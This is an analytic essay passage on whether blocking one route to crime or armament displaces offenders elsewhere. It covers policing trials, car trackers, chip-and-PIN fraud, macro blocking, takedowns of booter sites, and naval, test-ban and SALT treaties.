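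### What the reviews found

The most cited review, Guerette and Bowers's *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting and cameras to make crimes harder or riskier to commit. The evaluations contained 574 observations, each a check for one kind of side effect. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of these observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

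The 26% is a share of observations, not the share of prevented crimes that moved. Where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the gain from the defence. The evidence is also rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the original studies had designs too weak to show whether either had occurred.

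Guerette and Bowers left out studies of targeted police tactics. These are covered in a Campbell Collaboration review by Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (2011). The reviewers found 44 studies of crackdowns, hot-spot patrols and similar tactics, and could combine 16 of them statistically. Crime fell significantly where the police concentrated their efforts. In the surrounding areas the average change was not significant, though it leaned towards diffusion.

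Offenders may move further than the next few streets, so Telep and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, reviewed defences that covered areas larger than a hot spot. They found 43 studies and combined the results of 20. Crime again fell in the treated areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

A later review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, covered studies published up to March 2021 and found some form of displacement in 38 of the 69 (55%) that tried to measure it. This is compatible with Guerette and Bowers's figure of 26%, because CREST counted studies, while Guerette and Bowers counted observations, with between five and six per evaluation. If each observation had an independent 26% chance of showing displacement, about 80% of evaluations would show it at least once.

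CREST also reports diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that tried to measure it. That proportion is probably higher than is typical, because researchers may be more likely to look for diffusion after noticing that nearby crime has fallen.

Displacement is hard to detect in a small study, so a finding of "no significant displacement" is limited evidence that none occurred. *Does hot spots policing have meaningful impacts on crime?* (2026) recalculates the average reduction in crime where hot spots policing is used as 16%. Suppose a treated area has 100 crimes a year and its surroundings have 300. If all 16 prevented crimes moved to the surroundings, the count there would rise to 316, an increase of about 5%. Chance alone often changes a count of 300 by more than that, so a study of one such site could miss complete displacement. Combining studies makes displacement easier to detect, but only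 if enough of them are good.

### A study designed to find displacement

Most evaluators looked for displacement only after measuring whether crime fell in the target area, but Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2006) made displacement their main question in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* They chose two small areas of Jersey City, New Jersey, one with a lot of street prostitution and the other with drug dealing and violence, and drew two rings around each. They avoided places where a physical barrier would have stopped offenders from moving or where crime nearby was already so high that an increase would not show.

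The police then concentrated on the target areas. In the drug area, a task force of nine officers replaced the usual two. Officers had instructions not to give the rings extra attention, and had to justify any arrest they made there. Meanwhile, trained observers watched single blocks for 20 minutes at a time and counted what they saw, making more than 6,000 observations.

*The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (2010) reports that observed prostitution fell by almost 70% in the target area in the first month. Adjusted for citywide trends, it also fell by 63% in the inner surrounding ring and 55% in the outer one. Observed drug activity fell by 55% in its own target area. It fell in the surrounding rings too, but those falls were not significant at the 5% level because there was so little drug activity there to begin with.

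This is good evidence that crime did not move to nearby streets in Jersey City, but it comes from only two sites, with no comparison sites elsewhere. The researchers dropped a planned burglary site because the police did not carry out the plan consistently. Besides guarding the streets, the police prosecuted 21 repeat violent offenders in the drug area and tried to keep them in jail before trial. Someone in jail cannot move to the next street, so part of the result comes from removing offenders, which locks and metal detectors do not do.

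### The Bogotá trial

A much larger trial in Colombia had a less favourable result. Blattman, Green and colleagues (*Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, 2021) worked with the city of Bogotá to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. They found no significant reduction in crime and some signs that property crime had moved to nearby streets.

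In a 2019 version of their paper, Blattman and colleagues report that police roughly doubled their time on 756 streets, from 92 minutes a day to 169. Their best estimate is that the patrols and services together prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, but that total crime in the city rose by about 800, or 2%. They estimate that property crimes rose by 990 and violent crimes fell by 177. The difference between the two changes is statistically significant, although the rise in total crime could be due to chance.

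Taken literally, these estimates imply about 900 extra crimes on other streets. Displacement can hardly explain all of them, because the treated streets had only about 100 fewer crimes, and offenders who moved would have had to commit nine crimes for each one they gave up. Random error probably accounts for much of the gap. Almost 78,000 streets outside the experiment were within 250 metres of a street in it, so 900 extra crimes amount to about one for every 86 of these streets over eight months.

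Blattman and colleagues conclude that they can rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2%. But 2% of the city's crime is about 800 crimes, eight times the number they think were prevented on the treated streets, so the trial neither supports nor excludes the idea that benefits spread.

The Bogotá trial may matter more as a warning about earlier studies, half of which had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. They were too small to detect effects of the size estimated in Bogotá. Blattman and colleagues think that all the earlier trials taken together almost certainly still can't rule out large harmful effects on nearby streets.

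Blattman and colleagues suggest that property and violent crime might respond differently to policing because crimes with a sustained motive are likely to move more often than crimes of passion. A thief who needs money still needs it after seeing a police officer, and can steal on another street. Someone about to hit a man in an argument may have calmed down by the time the officer leaves.

Two other studies they cite fit this account. In Mexico, drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased. In India, drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads, since they still had to get home.

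### Hidden and visible car trackers

Two studies of Lojack, in different countries, show how much displacement can depend on what offenders know. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If a thief takes the car, the police or the company can switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal.

In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter used to track stolen cars. Thieves could not avoid protected cars, so every theft in the area became riskier. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack was available. According to a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), every three devices installed in central cities prevented about one theft a year.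 Theft also fell in the rest of the state, though by less, and rates of other crimes did not change much. Car thieves therefore don't seem to have moved to the suburbs or taken up burglary in large numbers.

In Mexico, the makers of Lojack agreed to supply it only to Ford, which fitted it to certain models in four states. The device was hidden, but Ford dealers advertised the programme in the local media, so thieves could tell which models to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, or 119 fewer thefts a year. In states without the programme, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year, so 18% of the reduction was displaced to those states.

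Gonzalez-Navarro did not find clear evidence that thieves turned to other models. This makes sense if they were stealing cars for parts, because a buyer who needs a door for a Ford Windstar can't use one from a different model. The closest substitute would then be the same model in another state. A researcher who looked only at the surrounding streets would have missed the displacement to other states.

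Gonzalez-Navarro compares thefts before and after the trackers arrived, allowing for each state's trend. Comparing states with and without the programme would not have worked, because any displaced thefts would have raised the figures in the comparison states. With the before-and-after comparison, though, anything else that changed theft of those models at the same time would look like an effect of Lojack.

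The two studies also don't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the countries differ in other ways. For example, more than half of car thefts in Mexico were at gunpoint. But the difference is in the direction that the earlier models of hidden defences predict. The visible defence's success is more surprising. Thieves knew which cars to avoid and could have stolen unprotected ones, yet there were still about 97 fewer thefts a year after subtracting displaced thefts.

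Secrecy also spreads the benefits of protection to people who didn't buy it. Owners of hidden trackers in the United States received less than a tenth of the total benefit, while everyone else's cars became safer at their expense. Ayres and Levitt conclude that private buyers will install too few trackers. By contrast, the owners Bier describes bought too much protection, which sent attackers to somebody else.

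### Why offenders may not move

In Jersey City, Weisburd and colleagues interviewed 98 people whom the police had arrested in the two areas. Only about a tenth, including three prostitutes and six people from the drug area, said they had moved. Most lived near where they worked and knew people there who could help if something went wrong. One man said of dealing away from home, "That's how people get themselves killed." Other good sites were also often already taken.

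Offenders also didn't know where the police operation ended or how long it would last. They could reasonably assume that a crackdown on one block would extend to the next, which may be why crime fell in the rings too.

Many crimes are not worth much extra trouble to the offender. In Bennett and Wright's 1984 interview study, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some took a failed attempt as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. In the earlier models' terms, the cost of switching, *s*, was small in money but still more than many of the burglars expected to gain.

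The criminologist Nick Tilley has offered a thought experiment on the same point. If people removed every lock, alarm and guard, crime would surely increase, so existing security must be preventing some crime altogether instead of just moving it. The argument is sound, but it only refutes the view that all blocked crime moves elsewhere. It does not help predict whether the next lock will displace a tenth of the crime it stops or nine tenths.

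### Changes of method

Nearly all these studies are best at detecting whether crime moves to another place. There is much less evidence for a defender who wants to know whether attackers will change weapons, targets or techniques.

Of the observations that Guerette and Bowers collected, only 14% concerned switches to other targets and 5% switches to other times. Evaluators found displacement in 33% and 36% of these, respectively, compared with 23% for movement to other places. Researchers may have checked for switches in target or time only where they had reason to expect them, so the higher figures could be misleading. Still, they suggest that the overall rate of 26% might have been higher if evaluators had looked for every kind of displacement equally often.

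The Jersey City study shows how a change of method can look like a reduction in crime. Few offenders moved away, but Weisburd and colleagues say it was not uncommon for them to change how they worked. Some prostitutes arranged to meet clients without going out on the street, which observers counting street activity would record as less prostitution. Residents may well have preferred the new arrangement, so the displacement could be benign, but the 70% fall overstates how much prostitution stopped.

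In 2004 Kate Bowers and two colleagues studied a scheme that blocked access to the backs of houses. The total number of burglaries fell substantially, but after a delay, burglars began to enter more often from the front. To measure both effects, an evaluation would have to run long enough to detect the change of method and count all burglaries, not only those through the front door.

CREST found few other examples. After householders marked their property, burglary of homes fell but burglary of businesses rose. After security was tightened at the port of Rotterdam, cocaine smugglers kept using the port but recruited its employees to help them get past the checks. CREST warns that the shortage of evidence on targets, tactics and recruitment matters particularly for terrorism, because attackers choose all three carefully.

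### From street crime to mass harm

Unlike most of the offenders in these studies, someone planning to kill a large number of people may stay motivated for years, so a delay would not remove the motive, and the attacker would have time to find out where a defence ends. Uncertainty about that boundary, which kept drug dealers off neighbouring blocks, would then do less to protect undefended routes. Drug traffickers, who did move elsewhere, are a closer comparison in this respect than burglars.

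However, an attacker with a lasting motive may still lack the skills for another route. Determined attackers could therefore be more willing than thieves to switch routes but less able to do so. Studies of street crime cannot show which difference matters more.

Even when the rate of displacement is low, at least one attacker is likely to switch successfully if there are enough of them. Suppose a defence blocks ten people who each want to cause mass harm, and each has an independent 18% chance of switching successfully, the same as the share of thefts that moved in Mexico. The expected number of attacks falls from ten to 1.8, a large improvement, but the chance that at least one person switches is still 86%. The 22 extra thefts only modestly reduce the benefit of preventing car theft, whereas a single successful switch by someone seeking mass harm could be the worst event on record.

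## Payment fraud and cybercrime: what defenders' data show

Banks and security companies can often check for displacement more easily than the police. When burglars leave a street, evaluators have to guess where they went, but a bank that stops one kind of card fraud usually records the other kinds too. But these records cover only what defenders detect, and the totals also change for reasons unrelated to the defence, such as growth in online shopping.

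### Chip cards in Britain

Criminals could copy the magnetic stripe on older payment cards, but a chip is hard to counterfeit. British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards in 2004. Criminals who had relied on counterfeit cards could turn to remote purchases, where the buyer gives card details online, by phone or by post and no machine reads the chip.

The first results seemed to show this move. Remote fraud rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million a year later, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK*. APACS, then the banks' payments association, believed that chips had forced fraudsters online. But total card fraud fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million over the same period, so other card fraud fell by £53.6 million. Even if displacement caused the entire £20.4 million rise in remote fraud, the net reduction was still 62%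 of the fall in other card fraud.

Online shopping could also explain the rise. Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost 504 million in UK* reports that online card payments had grown fivefold since 1999, or about 38% a year. Remote fraud grew by 29%. If online spending was still growing at its earlier pace, remote fraud would have risen at least that much even without displacement. But the fraud figures also include phone and postal orders, which probably grew more slowly, so some displacement remains likely.

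The later figures come from APACS and its successors, most recently UK Finance, the banks' trade body. They ignore inflation.

| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases | All card fraud | Lost per £100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £129.7m | £70.2m (first half only) | £504m | 14.1p |
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m | £609.9m | 12p |
| 2013 | £43.4m | £301.1m | £450.4m | 8.5p |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m | £594.9m | 5.7p |

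Counterfeit fraud on British cards was higher in 2008 than before chips were introduced, and Statista's *Value of annual counterfeit losses on UK-issued debit and credit cards* shows that year as the peak. Chips had reduced fraud in British shops, where losses fell by 67% between 2004 and 2009, according to Electronic Payments International. But copies of British cards could still be used in countries without chip readers. Fraud abroad on British cards rose by 77% in 2007, to £207.6 million, and FashionCapital's *Fraud the Facts 2008* lists the United States as the leading location.

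Total card fraud losses were 21% higher in 2008 than in 2004, so an evaluation that stopped in 2008 could have judged chip and PIN a failure. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* attributes most of the problem to remote purchases and fraud abroad, neither of which the chip protected. Total losses then fell to £365.4 million in 2010, according to Action Fraud's *Fraud losses on cards drop*. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* attributes the long decline in counterfeiting to the spread of chips around the world, so displacement abroad lasted only until other countries adopted the same defence.

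Remote fraud continued, reaching £506.4 million in 2018. The last column of the table shows losses as a share of spending, to allow for the growth in card use. Finextra's *UK online banking crime rises as card and cheque fraud falls* gives the 2004 ratio, and the 2013 ratio uses the £532 billion of card spending reported in Finextra's *Fraud losses on UK cards on the up*. By this measure, losses have fallen by 60% since 2004. Chips explain only part of this fall, because banks have also become better at stopping suspicious payments. In 2025 they stopped £1.33 billion of card fraud, more than twice what criminals stole.

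Banks also added security checks to online payments. Criminals have found ways round these, but the average loss per case of remote fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. The number of cases more than doubled, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses barely changed. The smaller loss per case fits ASB's point that attackers who have to get round a countermeasure may end up with a less harmful attack. However, the fraud also affected far more cardholders, although banks refund nearly all of them.

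Some fraudsters may have moved from card fraud to scams that trick people into making a payment themselves. In 2025 losses from these scams rose by £92 million, while losses from payments that customers had not authorised fell by £41 million. The rise is too large for displacement from unauthorised fraud to explain all of it. UK Finance says victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise they have been scammed, so many of the scams recorded in 2025 probably began earlier.

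### Chip cards in the United States

The United States adopted chips about a decade later. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that chip payments rose from 3.2% of in-person card spending in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. In-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, but remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Taken at face value, the increase in remote fraud was about 1.5 times the in-person decrease.

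Americans also spent more on their cards in 2016, especially on remote purchases. Gerdes and colleagues give fraud rates per dollar spent, so we can calculate how much fraud there would have been in 2016 if the 2015 rates had continued.

| | In person | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud in 2016 at the 2015 rate | $3.79bn | $3.77bn |
| Actual fraud in 2016 | $2.91bn | $4.57bn |
| Difference | −$0.88bn | +$0.80bn |

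Growth in remote spending accounts for about a third of the rise in remote fraud. On this estimate, the remaining $0.80 billion offsets about 90% of the saving from reduced in-person fraud.

That estimate assumes that fraud rates would have stayed level without chips, but they had been rising. In a separate survey of banks, the Federal Reserve found that the combined rate for card payments and cash withdrawals rose by about 35% between 2012 and 2015, or 10.6% a year. If the in-person and remote rates would both have risen by another 10.6% in 2016 without chips, then chips prevented $1.28 billion of in-person fraud, and remote fraud rose by only $0.40 billion more than the trend explains. Subtracting that rise leaves more than two thirds of the in-person reduction. The result depends as heavily on the assumed trend as the displacement quotient for burglary did on the choice of control area.

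The Federal Reserve has not estimated these rates since 2016, according to the Kansas City Fed, one of its regional banks. Debit card figures are less encouraging. In April 2025 the Kansas City Fed reported that, on networks that use separate messages to approve and settle a payment, the counterfeit fraud rate had not declined after the move to chips, and fraud with lost or stolen cards had increased. Between 2021 and 2023, counterfeit fraud fell on those networks but rose on networks that use a single message for both steps, according to Orrick's *Kansas City Fed reports shifts in debit card fraud trends* (2026). Fraud with lost or stolen cards rose on both types of network.

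The PIN may account for some of the difference between the two countries. A chip makes a card hard to copy but doesn't stop a thief from using the card itself. The British defence combined the chip with a PIN, which makes a stolen card harder to use, and British losses on lost and stolen cards fell by 58% between 2004 and 2009, according to Electronic Payments International. Many American chip cards work without a PIN. Gerdes and colleagues found that in 2015, before chips were common in the United States, in-person payments and withdrawals with a PIN had less than a third of the fraud rate of in-person payments without one.

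### Blocking macros in Office files

Macros are small programs inside Office documents that automate repetitive tasks. Criminals and state-backed groups had long used them to install malicious software. Microsoft announced in October 2021 and February 2022 that it would block macros by default, and began doing so in 2022. Wixey's *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* notes that Microsoft briefly reversed the change that July.

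Attackers switched from macros to other types of attachment within months. The use of macros in malicious email campaigns fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, according to *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* by the security company Proofpoint. Computer Weekly reports that Proofpoint counted just under 70 campaigns with the main type of macro in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022. Over the same period, the use of container files and shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. At least ten groups started using shortcut files after February 2022, according to Security Affairs' *Threat actors use new attack techniques after Microsoft blocked macros by default*.

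These percentages start from different bases, so they don't show whether malicious attachments became rarer overall. Suppose that for every 100 macro attachments in October 2021 there were 10 of the replacement types. By June 2022 there would be 34 macro attachments and about 27 replacements, a total fall of 44%. If there had been 50 replacements to begin with, the total would have risen from 150 to about 171. The total would have fallen only if there were fewer than about 38 replacements at the start. Information Security Buzz reports that shortcut files alone rose by 1,675%, so they must have started from a small base, but container files may not have.

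Even a reliable total would count attempts rather than harm, which depends on how many recipients open the file. Proofpoint also sees only the email that reaches its own systems, and its analysts selected the campaigns they counted. The comparison begins before the block took effect, so part of the fall may reflect ordinary variation or attackers who used the several months' notice Microsoft had given to prepare early.

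Switching was easy because attackers had to change very little. A group could keep its mailing lists, malware and methods of making money, and replace only the type of file. This counts as displacement if the route is defined as macros, but as escalation if it is defined as malicious email. The second definition is more useful to a company deciding whether it still needs to filter its email.

### Police action against attack-for-hire sites

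A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and many customers use them against opponents in online games.

To measure the effect of police action, *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used attack records from decoy computers and the running totals that booters publish to attract customers. It modelled the usual trend and seasonal pattern in attacks, then looked for periods when attacks fell below that pattern. The last two rows of the table come from *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), which studied a larger campaign that began in December 2022. The final column is the size of each fall multiplied by its length, which gives the number of normal weeks' worth of attacks removed.

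| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing of a booter operator, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police close the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing in another case, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
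| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| Police seize 13 web addresses, May 2023 | No clear effect | – | – |

The December 2018 seizures therefore prevented about 6% of a year's attacks. Attack volume had almost fully recovered within a few months of each of these events.

Even these modest figures may be too high. Collier and colleagues identified the dips first and then looked for matches among more than a dozen events in the news, so a dip could have coincided with one by chance. They are cautious about cause and effect, but note that the dips varied between countries in ways that make sense. After the closure in April 2018, for example, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, probably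 in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

A drop in attacks around Christmas is a more serious problem for the 2022 estimate. The regressions by Vu and colleagues imply that attacks fell by 39%, 43%, 16% and 13% in four datasets, after adjusting for trend and season. But in the datasets with the 39% and 16% falls, attacks had also dropped by 37% and 18% around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues accept that the takedown alone may have reduced attacks by less than their figures suggest.

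Of the 48 booters that police closed in December 2022, 25 came back under new web addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 that police closed the following May returned, and nine of those had also been closed in December. The operators most willing to give up had probably left by then. The median time between registering a new address and reopening also fell, from eight hours to two.

### Where the customers went

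The reopened booters attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Customers must have gone elsewhere or been replaced by new ones. Vu and colleagues logged visits to the seized addresses and found that a quarter of visitors tried more than one, so at least some knew of an alternative. The two largest booters, which escaped both seizures, kept growing at about the same rate. Smaller new sites accounted for most of the recovery.

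Switching had been harder in 2018. The FBI closed two of the three largest booters, leaving the third with about 60% of the market. Some customers tried smaller sites, but a sudden influx can overwhelm a small booter so that its attacks stop working. Growth resumed only in March 2019, when one of the closed sites returned under a similar name. Limited capacity can therefore delay even attackers who know where to go and can afford the price.

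Collier and colleagues also noticed that after March 2019 the booters' own totals kept rising while the decoys recorded little growth. They think booters were moving to types of attack that the decoys cannot detect. A researcher with only the decoy data would have credited the police with a lasting improvement.

Customers of a booter need no technical skill, so the main obstacles to switching are finding another site and paying for it. Measures that made either step harder did comparatively well. The forum's closure in 2016 had the longest effect in the table, probably because customers had used the forum to find and compare booters. An earlier study that Collier and colleagues cite found that after PayPal closed booters' accounts, only 11% of one booter's PayPal customers switched to paying in Bitcoin. The rest may have moved to other booters, but the original booter lost most of its PayPal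 customers.

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for search advertisements warning potential customers that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones continued to rise, but growth in Britain resumed after the campaign ended. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues. The warnings may have worked where closing a site did not because someone who has never bought an attack has no supplier to replace.

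Shared suppliers are another weak point. Some booters resell attacks that a larger one carries out, and when police closed the largest in April 2018, several smaller ones disappeared too. Vu and colleagues found that ten suppliers accounted for 97% of the automated requests reaching the seized addresses. Many of these requests probably came from resellers. Closing one supplier can stop many sellers at once, but they can recover together if they find another supplier.

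Police often act against booters just before Christmas, when attacks usually increase because people spend their holidays playing games. A six-week fall in attacks is more useful during this period than in a quiet month, even if every customer has found another booter by February.

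## Arms control: limits on one weapon and growth in others

An arms treaty closes one route to military advantage and leaves others open, much as a metal detector blocks only some of a hijacker's options. Unlike hijackers, the states a treaty restrains also write it. They may leave a weapon out because they already plan to build it, and building it later would then look like displacement caused by the treaty. Distinguishing displacement from an existing plan requires knowing what each state was doing before it signed.

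### Battleships and cruisers

Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It set a ratio for battleships and aircraft carriers of 5:5:3 between the first three navies, with about 1.7 each for France and Italy, according to a history from Kansas State University. New battleships could weigh up to 35,000 tons and carry 16-inch guns, while cruisers, a smaller type of warship, could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers each navy could build, as Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains.

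The Washington Naval Treaty effectively stopped the construction of new battleships for a decade and shifted the emphasis to large cruisers, according to Pen & Sword Books' summary of its naval history *Warships After Washington*. Designers also found ingenious ways to fit more power into ships of the permitted size. Limiting the size of cruisers but not their number encourages every navy to build them as large as allowed, because a smaller cruiser would be at a disadvantage against a rival's.

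The treaty probably caused part of this shift, since it freed money and shipyards that navies would otherwise have used for battleships. But navies also needed cruisers for work that battleships did badly, such as patrolling distant trade routes, and would have built some without the treaty. Nobody can observe how many, so the number of cruisers they built after 1922 is only an upper limit on the number they built because of the treaty.

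Even if navies had moved all the tonnage they gave up in battleships into cruisers, they would have lost firepower. The tonnage of one 35,000-ton battleship is enough for three and a half 10,000-ton cruisers. A battleship shell twice as wide as a cruiser shell of the same shape weighs eight times as much, so if every ship carried the same number of guns, the cruisers would fire less than half the weight of shells that the battleship could.

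In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan met in London and extended the limits to smaller ships. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the new totals for destroyers as 150,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 105,500 for Japan. The negotiators anticipated that navies might build larger ships and call them destroyers, so they limited each destroyer to 1,850 tons. They found it harder to agree on cruisers.

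### Nuclear tests

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests because banning them would have required on-site inspections, which worried the Soviet government, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

The table sums yearly counts from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. It leaves out 1959 and 1960, when neither country tested, and 1963 itself. It counts the few underwater tests with the atmospheric ones.

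| Period | US, atmosphere | US, underground | Soviet, atmosphere | Soviet, underground | Both countries, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–58 | 124 | 21 | 65 | 0 | 53 |
| 1961–62 | 39 | 67 | 136 | 2 | 122 |
| 1964–68 | 0 | 229 | 0 | 75 | 61 |

EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* reports that underground testing increased after the treaty, which is true of the Soviet Union but not of the United States. American underground tests averaged 50 a year in 1962–63 and 46 a year in 1964–68. The United States carried out 57 of its 96 tests underground in 1962, so its move underground began before the treaty, which completed it. The Soviet Union had carried out only two underground tests before 1963, so the treaty almost certainly caused its move.

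How much Soviet testing moved underground after the treaty depends on the years used for comparison. Soviet tests in the atmosphere had averaged 68 a year in 1961–62, and underground tests rose by 14 a year after the treaty, about a fifth of that average. But 1961 and 1962 followed a long pause, and both countries may have had a backlog of designs to test. In 1955–58 the Soviet Union averaged 16 tests a year, and compared with those years, the 15 underground tests a year after the treaty replaced nearly all the earlier testing.

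How well the treaty worked also depends on which harm it was meant to prevent. If the harm is radioactive fallout, the displacement was benign, because a fully contained underground explosion releases very little, according to the United Nations. Containment sometimes failed, though there was still much less fallout than before. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that radioactive gas and particles from both countries' tests crossed borders, and that the two governments tacitly agreed not to publicise it. If the harm is the development of new warheads, the treaty did much less good, since the two countries carried out nearly 1,200 more tests underground.

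France and China did not sign the treaty, and they tested in the atmosphere nearly 70 times after 1963. This was not displacement either, because the treaty had not blocked any route they were using.

### Missiles and warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union completed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Their Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years while they negotiated further limits, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). The United States could keep 1,054 silos for land-based missiles and have up to 710 launch tubes on submarines, while the Soviet Union could keep 1,618 silos and have up to 950 tubes.

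The agreement did not limit warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Either side could therefore fit a missile with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. These warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs).

Warhead numbers then grew quickly. *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) estimates that the Soviet Union had 2,550 strategic warheads in 1972 and 7,488 in 1980. The US Defense Department's annual reports, which generally give lower figures, put the American total at 5,700 in mid-1972 and 9,200 at the start of 1980. According to Soviet records analysed in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), the number of modern Soviet land-based missiles stayed at about 1,400 from 1976 onwards. By 1978–79 almost 500 of those missiles had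 multiple warheads, more than 3,000 in all.

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) argues that SALT I spurred the arms race. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, warned in 1969 that if negotiators leave some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Smith wanted to ban MIRVs as well. President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wanted to keep them because they believed the United States would stay ahead in the technology.

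Kissinger gave a different account in a 1983 Time essay, *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that President Lyndon Johnson had decided to go ahead with MIRVs and that the Soviet Union had ignored American hints about a ban. Krepon (2016) quotes a judgement between the two accounts, that the refusal to ban MIRVs was the key decision in the history of SALT I, but that it was doubtful Nixon and Kissinger could have got a ban past the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviet Union to accept it.

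The dates support Kissinger on one point, since the growth in American warheads began before the treaty. Johnson approved the programme in January 1965, the first test flight took place in August 1968, and the first American MIRV missiles were ready for use in August 1970, 21 months before the treaty. There is also no sign that the treaty sped up the growth. By the Defense Department's figures, the United States added about 1,100 warheads a year in the 18 months before mid-1972 and slightly fewer than 1,000 a year in the following two years.

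The Soviet case is less clear. Podvig dates the start of work on the Soviet MIRV missiles to 1969 and 1970, and links it to an internal debate over how Soviet forces could survive an American first strike. The work began before the treaty, but talks had opened in November 1969, so Soviet leaders could have foreseen a limit on launchers. Once the limit was in force, the main way to add land-based warheads was to put more on each missile.

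A treaty can also cause growth in other weapons through domestic politics. *Overselling and Underperforming* (Trachtenberg, 2021), a sceptical history of arms control, notes that the Nixon and Carter administrations told the Senate that the SALT agreements required full funding for new nuclear weapons. If senators would otherwise have cut those programmes, this would be an unusual kind of displacement, because supporters of the limits would have caused it themselves to win votes. But a government that wanted the weapons anyway could have used the treaty to argue for them.

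MIRVs were partly a response to a defence. American officials justified them as a way to overwhelm Soviet anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming warheads. Kieninger describes the defences around Moscow as the trigger for the American programme, but dates the start of their construction to the summer of 1966, more than a year after Johnson's decision. If those dates are right, the United States escalated in response to a defence that it expected but that hardly existed yet. The other treaty of May 1972 limited each side to 200 anti-ballistic missiles, and later to 100. These limits removed much of the original reason for MIRVs, which the United States already had.

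Negotiators had only a short time to ban MIRVs. Satellites and radar could detect test flights, but after the tests nobody could count the warheads inside a missile without inspecting it, and the Soviet Union rejected inspections. Johnson had hoped to open talks in the autumn of 1968, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them by a year. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* attributes the lack of any limit on MIRVs to this delay, during which the United States finished developing a deployable version.

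Kissinger came to see the growth in warheads as harmful. When each missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses at least one missile for every enemy missile it destroys. MIRVs let one missile attack several. Podvig quotes a common American claim of the late 1970s that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of America's land-based missiles with only 210 of its own. With ten warheads on each, 210 missiles carry 2,100 warheads, or two for almost every American silo. With single warheads, the same attack would have taken 2,100 missiles, more than the Soviet Union had.

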